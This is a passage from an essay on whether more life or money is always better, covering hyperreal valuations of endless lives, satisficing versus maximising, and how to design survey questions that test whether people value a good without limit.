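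Toby Ord's theory in *Evaluating the Infinite* is more ambitious, because it calculates the value of an endless life from the values of its parts. It uses the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal values. To evaluate a life, one lists the running totals of its value. If every year is worth 1, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this list represents an infinite number, which Ord also calls ω. If the totals in one list are larger than those in another from some point onwards, the first list represents a larger number.

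| Life | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand years worth 1 each | 1, 2, … 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, … | 1,000 |
| Endless years worth 1 each | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| The same, but the first year is worth 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| Endless years worth 2 each | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |

If each year is worth 1, the endless life's running total passes that of the thousand-year life in year 1,001 and stays ahead. The same happens with any finite life made up of such years, so claim (e) is true of these lives.

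An endless supply can also be better than every finite amount without being infinitely good. On the levelling function, Ruth's totals after each decade are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. If ω counts the decades, an endless life is worth 2(1 − 2^(−ω)), which is more than any finite life but infinitesimally less than 2. With a hundred years guaranteed, Ruth would therefore refuse to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of immediate death to live forever, just as she refused it for a trillion years.

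Ord's theory depends on a general mathematical result about the hyperreals. If a suitable statement, such as a formula for a sum, is true of the totals up to every finite point, it is also true at infinity. The theory also makes an assumption about value, that an endless life is worth the total of its separate years. This assumption supplies what Nagel's induction lacks, but someone who cares about the inheritance has no reason to accept it. The friend's week-by-week comparison gives the assumption some support for happy years, but it shows only that the endless life is better, not by how much.

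Even if we add up the years, a series of improving options can end badly. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers a man called Donald two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. Otherwise he stays in Purgatory. Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Donald accepts n deals and then stops, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total value of n. Each new deal therefore seems worth taking. But if he accepts another deal at the end of every day in Hell, he never reaches Heaven, and his life is worth −ω. Ord doesn't claim to solve such puzzles of infinite choice.

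Some endless lives have no definite rank. Suppose Ruth's years are worth 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. Her running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, so they never stay on one side of zero. Ord has to decide whether the odd or the even positions in the list count, and either choice is mathematically allowed. Her life is worth ω/2 + ½ if the odd positions count and −ω/2 if the even ones do. Ord treats questions with such conflicting answers as indeterminate, so on his view there is no fact about whether this life is better than nothing.

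Infinite values don't settle Parfit's choice between the Century of Ecstasy and the Drab Eternity either. If each drab year is worth 0.01, the eternity is worth ω/100, which is more than any finite value the century could have. But if the total value of the drab years levels off below the value of the century as years are added, the century is better.

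## Wanting more and maximising

Suppose Ruth agrees that more happy years are always better, and even that an endless happy life would be better than any finite one. Her friend may still be wrong to conclude that she should get as much life as possible, whatever else she has to give up. That conclusion, claim (f), gets part of its appeal from the word "maximise", which people use in two senses.

To maximise can mean to choose the option one ranks highest overall. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, calls one such rule the optimality prescription: choose an action that no alternative exceeds in expected value. To maximise can also mean to get the greatest available quantity of a particular good, such as money or years of life. On the linear function, Ruth gave up twenty years to save her old friend's life. She chose the option she ranked highest, but got fewer years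 than she could have had.

When nothing else is at stake, choosing the option one ranks highest is the same as choosing the most of a good. If Ruth can have either twenty or thirty happy years, other things equal, she ranks thirty higher. But more of one good usually means less of another. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, points out that when economists speak of maximising utility, they assume the person has a limited budget.

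### Two ways to spend a hundred tokens

Suppose Ruth has 100 tokens. Each token buys either an extra week of happy life for her or a music lesson for her granddaughter, and she can spend fractions of a token. If x is the number of weeks and y the number of lessons, her utility might be either

ln x + ln y or x + ln y.

On both functions, more weeks are always better for her and their value has no ceiling. The same is true of lessons.

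| Weeks | Lessons | ln x + ln y | x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 7.54 | 29.32 |
| 50 | 50 | **7.82** | 53.91 |
| 75 | 25 | 7.54 | 78.22 |
| 98 | 2 | 5.28 | 98.69 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | **99.00** |
| 99.5 | 0.5 | 3.91 | 98.81 |

If Ruth's utility is ln x + ln y, where x is weeks and y is lessons, she does best by buying 50 of each. The marginal value of weeks (the value of a little more) is 1/x and that of lessons is 1/y, so whenever she has more weeks than lessons, she gains by moving some spending to lessons, and vice versa. If her budget doubles to 200 tokens, she buys 100 of each, and she still spends half on lessons however large the budget becomes.

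This is because the 49 tokens Ruth would save by giving up 49 lessons would buy only 49 more weeks. Enough weeks would compensate her for losing those lessons. The function ranks combinations by x × y, so 2,501 weeks and one lesson are better than fifty of each.

With utility x + ln y, the marginal value of weeks is always 1. Ruth buys lessons until their marginal value, 1/y, falls to 1, which happens at one lesson, and she spends the other 99 tokens on weeks. Any further tokens also go on weeks, so with 200 tokens she buys 199 weeks and still only one lesson. Yet she would always like another lesson, and the value of lessons has no upper limit. If her friend knew only that, he might wrongly predict that she would devote herself to her granddaughter's music.

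### When wanting more leads to devotion

People often infer that someone who always wants more of a good will devote nearly everything to it. This follows only if the good's marginal value does not fall relative to that of other goods as she gets more of it. Suppose this condition holds, and a token spent on weeks is already worth at least as much to Ruth as a token spent on anything else. Then the next token is also best spent on weeks, and so is every token after it.

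The condition is about relative value, so it doesn't matter whether her utility has a ceiling. We can relabel x + ln y as −1/(y × eˣ), which keeps every combination in the same order but always stays below zero. Ruth still buys 99 weeks and one lesson. On the new scale, each further week adds less than the one before, but having more weeks reduces the marginal value of lessons in the same proportion, so the value of a week relative to a lesson doesn't change. With ln x + ln y, her utility has no ceiling, yet she divides her tokens equally.

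A good can also take a growing share of someone's budget under a slightly weaker condition, that its marginal value falls more slowly than the other good's. If Ruth's utility from x weeks and y lessons is 2√x + ln y, she would spend a budget of 110 tokens on 100 weeks and 10 lessons, and a budget of 10,100 on 10,000 weeks and 100 lessons. The share she spends on weeks rises from about 91 to 99 per cent, although she also buys more lessons.

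Ruth might spend nearly all her tokens on weeks of life and still not satisfy claim (f), because her spending depends on prices. With utility x + ln y and 100 tokens, she buys 49 weeks and two lessons if a week costs two tokens, but only lessons if a week costs 100. To pursue weeks whatever she had to give up, she would need something like the dictionary ranking of concerts and crosswords, with weeks of life ranked first. Hardly anyone values a good this way, and her choice of ten years over the library gives her friend no reason to think she does.

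Some goods come closer than others to meeting the condition. A person who ranks outcomes by the Total Principle values the trillionth happy life as much as the first, so if each life takes the same resources to create, she has no reason to switch to other goods as the number of lives grows. Weeks of one's own life are less likely to meet the condition, because most people also want things to do and people to see in those weeks. As Ruth gains more time, she may care more about how she spends it.

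### Taking what is good enough

So far Ruth has always chosen the option she ranks highest. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires even this. On their view, called satisficing, a person may rationally take an option because it is good enough, even when a better one is available.

The idea comes from economics, where it had a more limited role. A firm might aim for a satisfactory profit and stop looking for improvements once it reached one. But Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon as saying that a firm with several satisfactory options will choose the best of those it knows about.

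Slote thinks that a rational person can also turn down something she would enjoy. He imagines someone at work in the afternoon, after a good lunch. She is neither hungry nor completely full, and she would enjoy a chocolate bar from the free refrigerator beside her desk. She isn't dieting, too busy or worried about spoiling her dinner, but she doesn't take one because she is fine as she is. Slote thinks that many of us would often do the same.

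It is easy to confuse satisficing with satiation. Satiation concerns what a person prefers, and satisficing concerns what she chooses given her preferences. Ruth might take ten years and decline twenty for any of these reasons:

| Why she takes ten years | How she ranks twenty happy years against ten, other things equal | Is her choice the option she ranks highest? |
|---|---|---|
| Her value function is peaked | Worse | Yes |
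| Her value function is capped | Equally good | Yes, tied with twenty |
| The extra ten would cost too much | Better | Yes |
| She is satisficing | Better | No |

Her friend sees the same refusal each time, but only the refusals in the first two cases count against the claim that she always prefers more years.

Slote's own example is harder to place in this table. He says that a moderate person has no desire to go beyond a certain point, even though she may know that going further would make her better off. She has reached satiation and chosen her favourite option if we rank the options by her preferences, but she has turned down a better one if we rank them by what would be best for her. Slote defends this difference between what she prefers and what is best for her by comparing it with self-sacrifice, where someone who gives up his life for others does what he most wants to do, but we shouldn't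 infer that dying was best for him.

If Slote is right about this gap, the friend can't establish claim (b) just by getting Ruth to admit that further years would be good for her, because she could admit this and still not want them.

### Local and global aims

Schmidtz offers a less radical explanation of why people settle for good enough. He distinguishes a local optimum, where one part of life goes as well as possible, from a global optimum, where life as a whole does. A person who insisted on the best house, job and wardrobe would have little time to enjoy them. She may do better overall by settling for a satisfactory version of most things.

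For Schmidtz, satisficing is a rule about when to stop searching. Suppose Ruth is selling her house and has an offer of £200,000 that will stay open. She thinks waiting another week would give her a one-in-ten chance of an offer £5,000 higher, which is worth £500 on average. If the worry and inconvenience of waiting would be as bad for her as losing £800, she should accept now. Someone who had decided in advance that £200,000 was enough would also accept, but without estimating any probabilities. Schmidtz stresses that the two sellers stop for different reasons and need different information. Working out the ideal moment to stop can take more effort than it is worth.

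Schmidtz describes a colleague, Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he visited had 85 per cent, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than a million pounds by thirty is satisficing, but she isn't moderate. Someone else may want the best possible life and find that it requires only a modest income. We can't tell whether a person thinks more would be better from the size of her aims or from her willingness to stop once she achieves them.

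### Refusing a costless improvement

Saving time and effort can't justify turning down a better option that is already available. Schmidtz imagines a seller who receives two satisfactory offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000, and who prefers the larger. She can't defend taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger is too, and a feature both offers share is no reason to choose one over the other. Schmidtz therefore thinks it is irrational to choose something merely because it is satisfactory while recognising a clearly better alternative.

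Philip Pettit had made the same objection to Slote. Narveson (2004), in *Maxificing*, similarly finds it "incomprehensible" that someone should choose the worse of two samples offered together, unless there are special reasons. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, gives the example of two kinds of ice cream that cost the same and are equally fattening. It seems very odd to choose the worse one simply because it is good enough. But if a shopper has already bought the worse one and sees a delivery of the better one on her way out, she can reasonably keep what she has, even though the shop would give her a refund. Going back would take some trouble, whereas her original choice required none.

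Slote replies that people sometimes choose rationally without a reason to prefer one option to the other, as when two staircases lead to the same room. This reply is weak because the staircases are equally good and the two offers aren't. His better reply is that a moderate person may count the fact that great wealth is far more than she needs as a reason to choose moderate wealth, even if someone who always wants the most wouldn't.

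But Slote doesn't apply this reply to every case. He agrees that someone content with $80,000 for a house may take a firm offer of $90,000, since holding out for more can seem like "grubbing" but accepting it when offered does not. He adds that in real life the seller can never be sure of not needing the extra $10,000. His best examples of refusing more are therefore those where the extra is certain to be useless or is too small to matter, and these are also the cases where satisficing is hardest to tell from satiation.

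In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker thinks the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. Suppose a person knows all her options and how they rank. She may pass up the best because something else matters to her, such as her family or another person's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation and finds it fairly uncontroversial. In the more radical kind of satisficing, she has no competing consideration and aims at a good enough amount purely for its own sake. Tucker argues that the existing defences of satisficing support at most motivated submaximisation, but he thinks the main objections to the radical kind also fail, leaving what he calls a stalemate.

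The critics seem to have the stronger argument when Ruth prefers the larger offer and gives up nothing by taking it. If she cares about money at all, whatever made $200,000 worth having is also a reason to take the extra $10,000. The snack case is less clear, because we can easily imagine the person not wanting it.

The friend's inference fails whether or not satisficing is rational. If it is irrational, Ruth must choose the option she ranks highest, but the two budgets show that this option needn't contain the most years. If it is rational, she may settle for less than her highest-ranked option.

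### Choices with no best option

Sometimes there is no highest-ranked option to choose. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that John Pollock published in 1983. Unlike ordinary fine wine, which eventually goes bad, a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it, since it would always be better later.

In Schmidtz's version the owner is immortal, and however long he has waited, he would do better to wait another day. Suppose the wine is worth n if he opens it on day n, and nothing if he never opens it. Then no day is the best one to open it. If he compares "today" with "tomorrow" each morning and chooses the better day, he never drinks the wine. Like Eve with Satan's Apple, he follows a series of improvements to an outcome worse than those he passed up.

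In the puzzle, claim (f) undermines itself. Someone who always prefers more, and who can have any finite amount she likes, can't get as much as possible, because there is no greatest finite amount. She must either stop at an amount she knows is worse than others she could have had, or get nothing.

Schmidtz thinks that the immortal should just pick a day, perhaps New Year's Eve. The immortal can't justify choosing that day over the next, but he can justify choosing some day, because otherwise he would wait forever. When he considers his life as a whole, he sees that he must settle on a day, even though no day is best.

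Tucker describes a genie who offers a person any level of wellbeing she names. According to Tucker, Roy Sorensen holds that any choice she makes is irrational because she could have named a higher level, while many other philosophers think she can rationally name some very high level. Sorensen's verdict follows if rationality always requires choosing the best available option. But this verdict makes every answer equally irrational, so it doesn't help her choose. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the requirement doesn't apply when there is no best option.

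Fairy tales in which the hero asks for a pot of gold raise a similar problem. Slote uses them as clear examples of rational satisficing, because the hero could have asked for more. But if more gold is always better and the hero may name any amount, this would be true of any amount he named, so even a person determined to get the most would have to stop somewhere. Slote partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people who can wish for anything, and are unsure how much further money would benefit them, are satisficers by necessity.

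Tenenbaum argues that more realistic projects can have the same feature. Mary wants to run a marathon some day. If she puts it off too long she will never do it, but she has no exact deadline, and many races would satisfy her. He thinks people can't maximise when they pursue such loosely defined aims, and so need a rule that lets them settle for good enough.

A ceiling on the wine's value makes it much easier to stop waiting, though there is still no best day to open the bottle. Suppose that opening it on day n is worth 2(1 − 2^(−n/10)), as on Ruth's levelling function. Each day is better than the one before, but by day 67 the wine is worth more than 99 per cent of the ceiling, so the owner can drink it knowing that he gives up very little. If the wine is instead worth n, he never reaches such a point, because some later day is always a hundred times better.

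Risk can create a best day to drink the wine even if its value has no ceiling. Suppose the wine is worth n on day n, but there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone breaks the bottle. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 multiplies the expected value by 0.99 × (n + 1)/n, which is above 1 before day 99, exactly 1 on day 99 and below 1 afterwards. The owner should therefore drink the wine on day 99 or day 100, which are equally good. If its value instead grew by 2 per cent a day, each day's wait would multiply the expected value by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. Waiting another day would then always increase the expected value, but if the owner kept waiting, someone would almost certainly break the bottle eventually.

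## How to write questions that test the unbounded case

Ruth's friend has been trying to infer what she thinks of immense amounts of life from her choices about small amounts. He could ask her directly, but "Would you like to live forever?" is a poor question because a "no" would be ambiguous. Ruth might expect to grow frail, not want to outlive her children, or think a thousand years would be plenty. He should decide which claim he is testing, then write a question with a possible answer that would refute it.

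### A question for each claim

For the questions about years, the friend tells Ruth that every year will be as healthy and enjoyable as a good year now, and that the people she loves will live as long as she does. For the questions about money, he tells her that nobody else will find out about the payment and that prices won't change.

To test whether more is always better, he can ask:

- Years: "You can have 100 more years or 1,000. Would you prefer the 1,000?"
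- Money: "You can have £10 million or £100 million. Would you prefer the £100 million?"

If Ruth says she would prefer a thousand years to a hundred, her answer rules out the capped and peaked functions, on which a thousand years are no better than a hundred, but she might still reach satiation later. If she says no, her answer refutes the claim that she always prefers more, because that claim has to hold for every pair of amounts. The friend should then ask whether she finds the two amounts equally good or would rather have the smaller.

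To test whether enough of the good outweighs any rival, he can ask:

- Years: "You can save the only copy of the book you spent your life writing, or you can have extra years. Is there any number of years you would choose over the book?"
- Money: "You can take a sum of money, but you will never enjoy music again. Is there any sum you would take?"

If Ruth says yes, that settles the matter only for this rival, but a no refutes the claim. If she maximises expected utility, a no also means that the utility of years is bounded, since no number of them is worth more than the book. Her old friend's life would be a worse rival, since she might refuse any number of years simply because she thinks it wrong to let someone die for her benefit.

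For the claim that a tiny chance of enough beats any sure amount, the questions need a gamble:

- Years: "You have ten years for certain. You can swap them for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life, but if you lose, you die tonight. Is there any length of life that would make you swap?"
- Money: "You have £10,000 for certain. You can swap it for a one-in-a-million chance of a larger sum, and otherwise you get nothing. Is there any sum that would make you swap?"

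If Ruth maximises expected utility and says yes to the first question, some length of life is worth more than a million times as much to her as ten years. This rules out any lower ceiling, but she might still refuse at one in a billion. If she says no, the claim is false and no length of life is worth that much to her. The friend can narrow down the ceiling by starting with an even chance and reducing the odds. If her utility followed the levelling function, for example, she would refuse the even chance.

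The questions about an endless supply are:

- Years: "Would a life that never ended, and that you could never choose to end, be better for you than a life of any finite length?"
- Money: "Would a bank account that refilled forever be better for you than any finite sum?"

A yes rules out preferences like those of the Ruth who cared only about her granddaughter's inheritance. It doesn't show that an endless life is infinitely good, because Ruth would also say yes if her preferences followed the levelling function. If she says no, the claim is false, though every longer finite life might still be better than every shorter one. If the friend let Ruth end the life when she liked, she might say yes only because she wanted to choose when to stop.

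Finally, for the claim that one should get as much of the good as possible:

- Years: "One treatment gives you 40 more years. Another gives you 39 and restores your sister's hearing. Should you take the 40?"
- Money: "One job pays £60,000. Another pays £59,000, and you like the people there much more. Should you take the first?"

If Ruth answers no, the claim is false, because she thinks she should give up some of the good for something else. Answering yes shows only that she doesn't think she should make this particular sacrifice. The word "should" matters, since people don't always do what they think they should. The survey researcher Stanley Payne described an early experiment in which 82 per cent of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, but only 63 per cent agreed when the word was "might".

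### Keeping everything else the same

People fill in what a question leaves out. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *Does the value of quality of life depend on duration?*, asked 27 university staff to value poor states of health lasting ten weeks or ten years. Some valued a state more highly when it lasted longer, and a few of them explained that they were hopeful about a cure or about future events in their lives. Those few were valuing something other than ten years in the state the interviewer had described.

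The friend therefore has to fix the quality of each year. He can say that the thousandth year will feel as good as the first, but he shouldn't say that it will add as much value to Ruth's life, because that tells her to use the linear function and her answer will reveal nothing. Even saying that the years will feel equally good removes the boredom that Williams thought unavoidable, so the friend could also ask a second version, in which Ruth predicts how much she would enjoy the later years.

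Removing side effects takes similar care. In the 33-country survey of ideal wealth, all the lotteries had the same odds because people might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risky investments or crime it would take to get rich (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

Respondents may also assume that a small amount of a good will bring a larger amount with it. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, imagines a survey about buying land where five endangered species live. One group hears that the purchase will protect all five species, and another hears that it will protect two. The second group may reason that the land will protect all five anyway, and so offer as much as the first. Ruth might similarly suppose that doctors who could give her a hundred extra years would soon be able to give her a thousand.

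When the amount of the good increases, the alternative and the chance of getting the good should stay the same. If Ruth chooses the book instead of a hundred years, the friend should next offer a thousand years against the same book. If he also replaces the book, he won't know which change altered her answer.

The amounts should grow at least tenfold each time, because some unbounded functions rise very slowly. On the logarithmic function, Ruth needs more than 1,330 years to outweigh a rival worth 3. If the friend started at ten years and added ten each time, she would refuse 133 offers before accepting one, whereas if he multiplied by ten each time, she would accept the fourth. Even tenfold steps can be too slow. To outweigh a rival worth 30, she needs more than 10³¹ years, so she would not accept until the 32nd offer. If he squared the number each time (10, 100, 10,000, 10⁸ and so on),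 she would accept the sixth.

### Letting people give an unlimited answer

Someone who picks the largest amount on a list may want even more, so questions about how much people want should include "as much as possible" as an answer. Questions about how much of one good would outweigh another should include "no amount would be enough". They also need a separate "I don't know", or people who are confused will choose "no amount".

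The friend should ask Ruth for her general rule as well as her choices in particular cases. Only a rule can cover every amount, but people may agree to one without noticing what it commits them to. Ruth might say that a tenfold gain is always worth a one-in-a-thousand risk but still be horrified by the last of the devil's deals. The friend can find such conflicts by asking about both.

The friend should then show Ruth the conflict and let her change the rule, change the particular answer or keep both. The Dutch students could respond to a similar challenge by leaving the form alone, but it would be better to make all three responses equally easy and ask for a reason. He should also keep her original answers, because pointing out the conflict may have influenced the revised ones.

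### The trade-off method

An answer like "no amount would be enough" doesn't reveal how the value of years rises before it levels off. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced a method that can trace the curve. To use it, the friend offers Ruth a choice between two gambles on the same coin toss:

- Heads gives her xₖ years, and tails gives her 10 years.
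- Heads gives her xₖ₊₁ years, and tails gives her 0 years.

He begins with x₀ = 0 and adjusts x₁ until she finds the two gambles equally good. He then puts her answer in place of x₀ and asks for x₂, and so on. If she maximises expected utility, each answer satisfies

½u(xₖ₊₁) + ½u(0) = ½u(xₖ) + ½u(10),

so

u(xₖ₊₁) − u(xₖ) = u(10) − u(0).

The extra years on heads always have to make up for the same loss on tails, so every step adds the same amount of utility.

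Suppose the friend tries this with Grace, who values x years at x/(x + 100). Ten years are worth 10/110, or 1/11, to her. Her kth answer is therefore worth k/11, so xₖ = 100k/(11 − k). The table compares her answers with those of Ruth, who has the linear function, and Leo, who values ten or more years at their base-10 logarithm.

| Step | Grace | Ruth (linear) | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
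| 2 | 22.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 450 | 90 | 10⁹ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 11 | no amount | 110 | 10¹¹ |

Grace's tenth answer is worth 10/11. The eleventh would have to be worth 1, a ceiling that no finite number of years reaches. Ruth's and Leo's steps never end. After three steps, the friend might well guess that Leo was the one with the ceiling, because his answers grow much faster than Grace's.

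The number of steps depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the value of the years on tails. Grace's ceiling is 11 times the value of ten years, so she has no answer at the eleventh step. On the levelling function, the ceiling is twice the value of ten years, so Ruth would have no answer at the second. If the friend offered Grace 100 years on tails instead of ten, she would also have no answer at the second step. He would find the ceiling in fewer steps but learn much less about the curve below it.

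The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require people to treat probabilities correctly. If Ruth suspects that the coin favours tails, she will ask for more years on heads, but each step will still add the same amount of utility as long as she gives heads the same weight every time. The coin could even be replaced by an event whose probability nobody knows. A drawback is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so one careless answer affects all the later ones. Ruth may also feel the missing ten years on tails as a loss, and dislike it more for that reason. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, extends the method to measure this loss aversion.

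Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. The questions started from six years instead of none. The 41 people analysed gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The gaps widen from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years added somewhat less utility than earlier ones. When the same people compared gambles with sure outcomes, their answers implied that the value of further years fell more steeply. A researcher who relied on those answers might therefore expect a ceiling where the trade-off method gives little sign of one.

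Wakker and Deneffe dropped four of the 54 participants because no fourth amount would have made them indifferent. These four are the most interesting participants for a test of bounded utility, but they may not have had a ceiling on their utility, because the form allowed only answers below 100 years. Wakker and Deneffe attributed the missing answers to the limited length of human life and the large time spans in their questions.

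Suppose Grace gets to the eleventh step and says that no amount would be enough. The friend can offer her a million years and then 10¹⁰⁰, and she will refuse both. But "no amount" covers infinitely many offers that he will never make, so her answer is still a statement about her preferences rather than an observed choice. It is useful evidence, particularly if she can explain why no number would be enough, and it is easier to refute than a vaguer answer because she would only have to accept one offer.

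### When larger numbers make no difference

All of these questions rely on people responding to the numbers in them. The best-known evidence that people may not comes from research that Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed shoppers at two malls in Georgia about migrating birds that die in ponds of waste oil. They asked each shopper the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

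The average payments were $80, $78 and $88, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Shoppers in the first group offered about four cents per bird, and those in the third offered less than a twentieth of a cent.

Carson, who defends such surveys, argues that careful design can generally avoid this problem. He concedes that the bird study is evidence of insensitivity, but he also reanalysed a smaller experiment by David Schkade and John Payne, in which 87 people answered the same questionnaire while thinking aloud.

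| Birds saved | Shoppers: average | Shoppers: median | Thinking aloud: average | Thinking aloud: average without the two largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $122 | $88 |

With two answers of $1,000 or more removed, the average rises at each step. Dropping answers after seeing the results is a doubtful way to establish a pattern, but it shows how much two people can affect the average in a small sample. Even without those answers, the average increases by less than two thirds while the number of birds increases a hundredfold.

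The shoppers may also have paid attention to the percentage of birds that died. Desvousges and colleagues told them that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route. Someone who cared whether the population survived could reasonably have regarded all three percentages as small.

A companion survey on oil spills had a different fault. One group considered a plan that would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from small spills. The other considered a plan that would do the same and also prevent 75 per cent of the damage from large ones. As Carson points out, the larger good came with a lower rate of success, so the plans differed in more than amount.

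The dispute began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. He and Jack Knetsch later suggested that people answering such questions are paying for moral satisfaction, so they offer about the same amount whatever the size of the good. Carson replies that Kahneman's graph shows a difference of about 50 per cent and that Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. He also counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, in response to critics who said that hardly anyone else had examined the problem.

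Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, estimated how much extra tax Norwegians would pay each year to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. The estimates rose from 1,086 kroner for a small spill to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 for larger ones, although only the smallest and largest estimates differed clearly. A statistical method that makes fewer assumptions gave 1,141 kroner for the smallest spill and 1,327 for the largest, so how strongly people appeared to respond to the size of the spill depended a good deal on the analysis.

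Researchers also disagree about how strong the response should be. Some measure it by elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1 per cent change in the amount. In the main Lofoten analysis, the elasticity was 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills. Lopes and Kipperberg cite researchers who accept any figure clearly above zero and others who suggest a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues continued the argument in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), a reply to a 2012 article by Desvousges and two co-authors.

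No minimum elasticity can be right for every good. If Grace's and Leo's payments matched the value they place on years, the elasticity at 10,000 years would be about 0.01 for Grace and 0.11 for Leo. Both would fail a test that required at least 0.2, even though they understand the numbers perfectly. Leo's elasticity keeps falling towards zero as the number of years increases, even though his utility has no ceiling.

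Payments are also limited as a test of unbounded value, because nobody can pay more than she has. Suppose Ruth would give all her savings for a thousand happy years. She can't offer more for a million, however much better she thinks they are. The questions about the book and the gambles avoid this problem, because the friend raises the amount on offer and Ruth doesn't have to name a price.

### Telling a ceiling from a misunderstanding

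If Ruth gives the same answer for a thousand years and a million, she may have a ceiling or she may just be thinking "a very long time" in both cases. The friend can start by checking that she can work with the numbers. He could ask how many eighty-year lives fit into each span, or give the spans in centuries and see whether her answers change.

He can also repeat the question with small amounts. Grace's answers would rise steeply between one year and ten and hardly at all between a thousand and a million. If someone's answers hardly change in either range, they are probably ignoring the numbers, since few people think ten happy years are no better than one.

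Gambles can provide a second check. The friend could offer a choice between 1,000 years for certain and a 90 per cent chance of 10,000. Grace would refuse the gamble, because the certain 1,000 years are worth 0.909 to her and the gamble is worth 0.891. Someone who thought of both spans as "a very long time" would refuse it too, since she would see a risk and no gain. But if the choice were between one year for certain and a 90 per cent chance of ten, Grace would take the gamble, while someone who ignored the number of years would probably still refuse it.

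It also matters whether each person sees one amount or several. Kahneman thought that researchers had missed the problem because they asked the same people about every amount, and people who see the numbers together may change their answers just to be consistent. But a shopper normally sees a small jar and a large one side by side, so a survey that shows her only one makes the task unusually hard. The friend could recruit more people, show each of them a single amount first, and compare the groups. He could then show everyone the other amounts and ask for reasons. An answer like "I would have done everything I care about by then" suggests a limit to how much the person wants, while "I can't picture it" suggests that the person had trouble grasping the number.

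Confusing wording can make people misunderstand a question. Carson describes a Roper poll in which 22 per cent of Americans seemed to say that the Holocaust had never happened. The question contained a confusing double negative, and when Roper reworded it, the figure fell to 1 per cent. A question like "Is there no number of years that would not be enough?" could easily make respondents appear to have an upper limit when they don't.

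In *A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003) checked that 51 students in Barcelona understood the task before starting. They gave the students a practice question to take home, later asked them to explain their answers, and went over the task again with anyone who seemed unsure. During the interview, students confirmed each final answer and could change earlier ones. People in the pilot sessions had found it hard to imagine living well beyond their life expectancy, so the longest period in the initial questions was 38 years. This limit makes sense for valuing back pain, but a test of unbounded value has to ask about longer periods. The friend could begin with familiar periods and move to longer ones only when Ruth can explain her answers.

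### Answers without consequences

Ruth can easily say that she would stake ten years on a coin toss, because nobody is going to toss the coin. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, co-author Kevin Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. The hypothetical payments were typically too high, with a median error of 35 per cent.

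Boyle's remedies include reminding people of their income and of other things they could buy, warning them in advance that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asking how certain they are of their answers. Lopes and Kipperberg used the last method, counting a yes as a no if the respondent's certainty was below 7 out of 10, which changed 149 of 1,400 answers. This rule is risky for the friend's purposes because someone who has never considered a million years of life may sincerely want them and still be unsure. The friend should therefore report the results both with and without the uncertain answers.

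If the questions are about money, he can make some of the choices real by picking one small gamble at random and paying out the result. This would show whether Ruth exaggerates when the stakes are £50, but not when they are £50 billion. If the questions are about years of life, he has no real choices to compare with her answers.

### Offers that people don't believe

Disbelief can imitate a ceiling exactly. Suppose Ruth has the linear function, on which n years are worth n/10. She fully believes an offer of ten years, but thinks an offer of a hundred has only one chance in ten of being genuine, and an offer of a thousand one chance in a hundred. In general, she gives an offer of n years a probability of 10/n, so its expected utility is

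(10/n) × (n/10) = 1.

Every offer of ten years or more is worth the same to her. The friend would conclude that she has the capped function, when she actually doesn't trust large promises.

Something similar may have weakened the response in Lofoten. The survey told people that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government took further measures, but it also asked how likely they thought each size of spill was. When Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for these beliefs, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.41.

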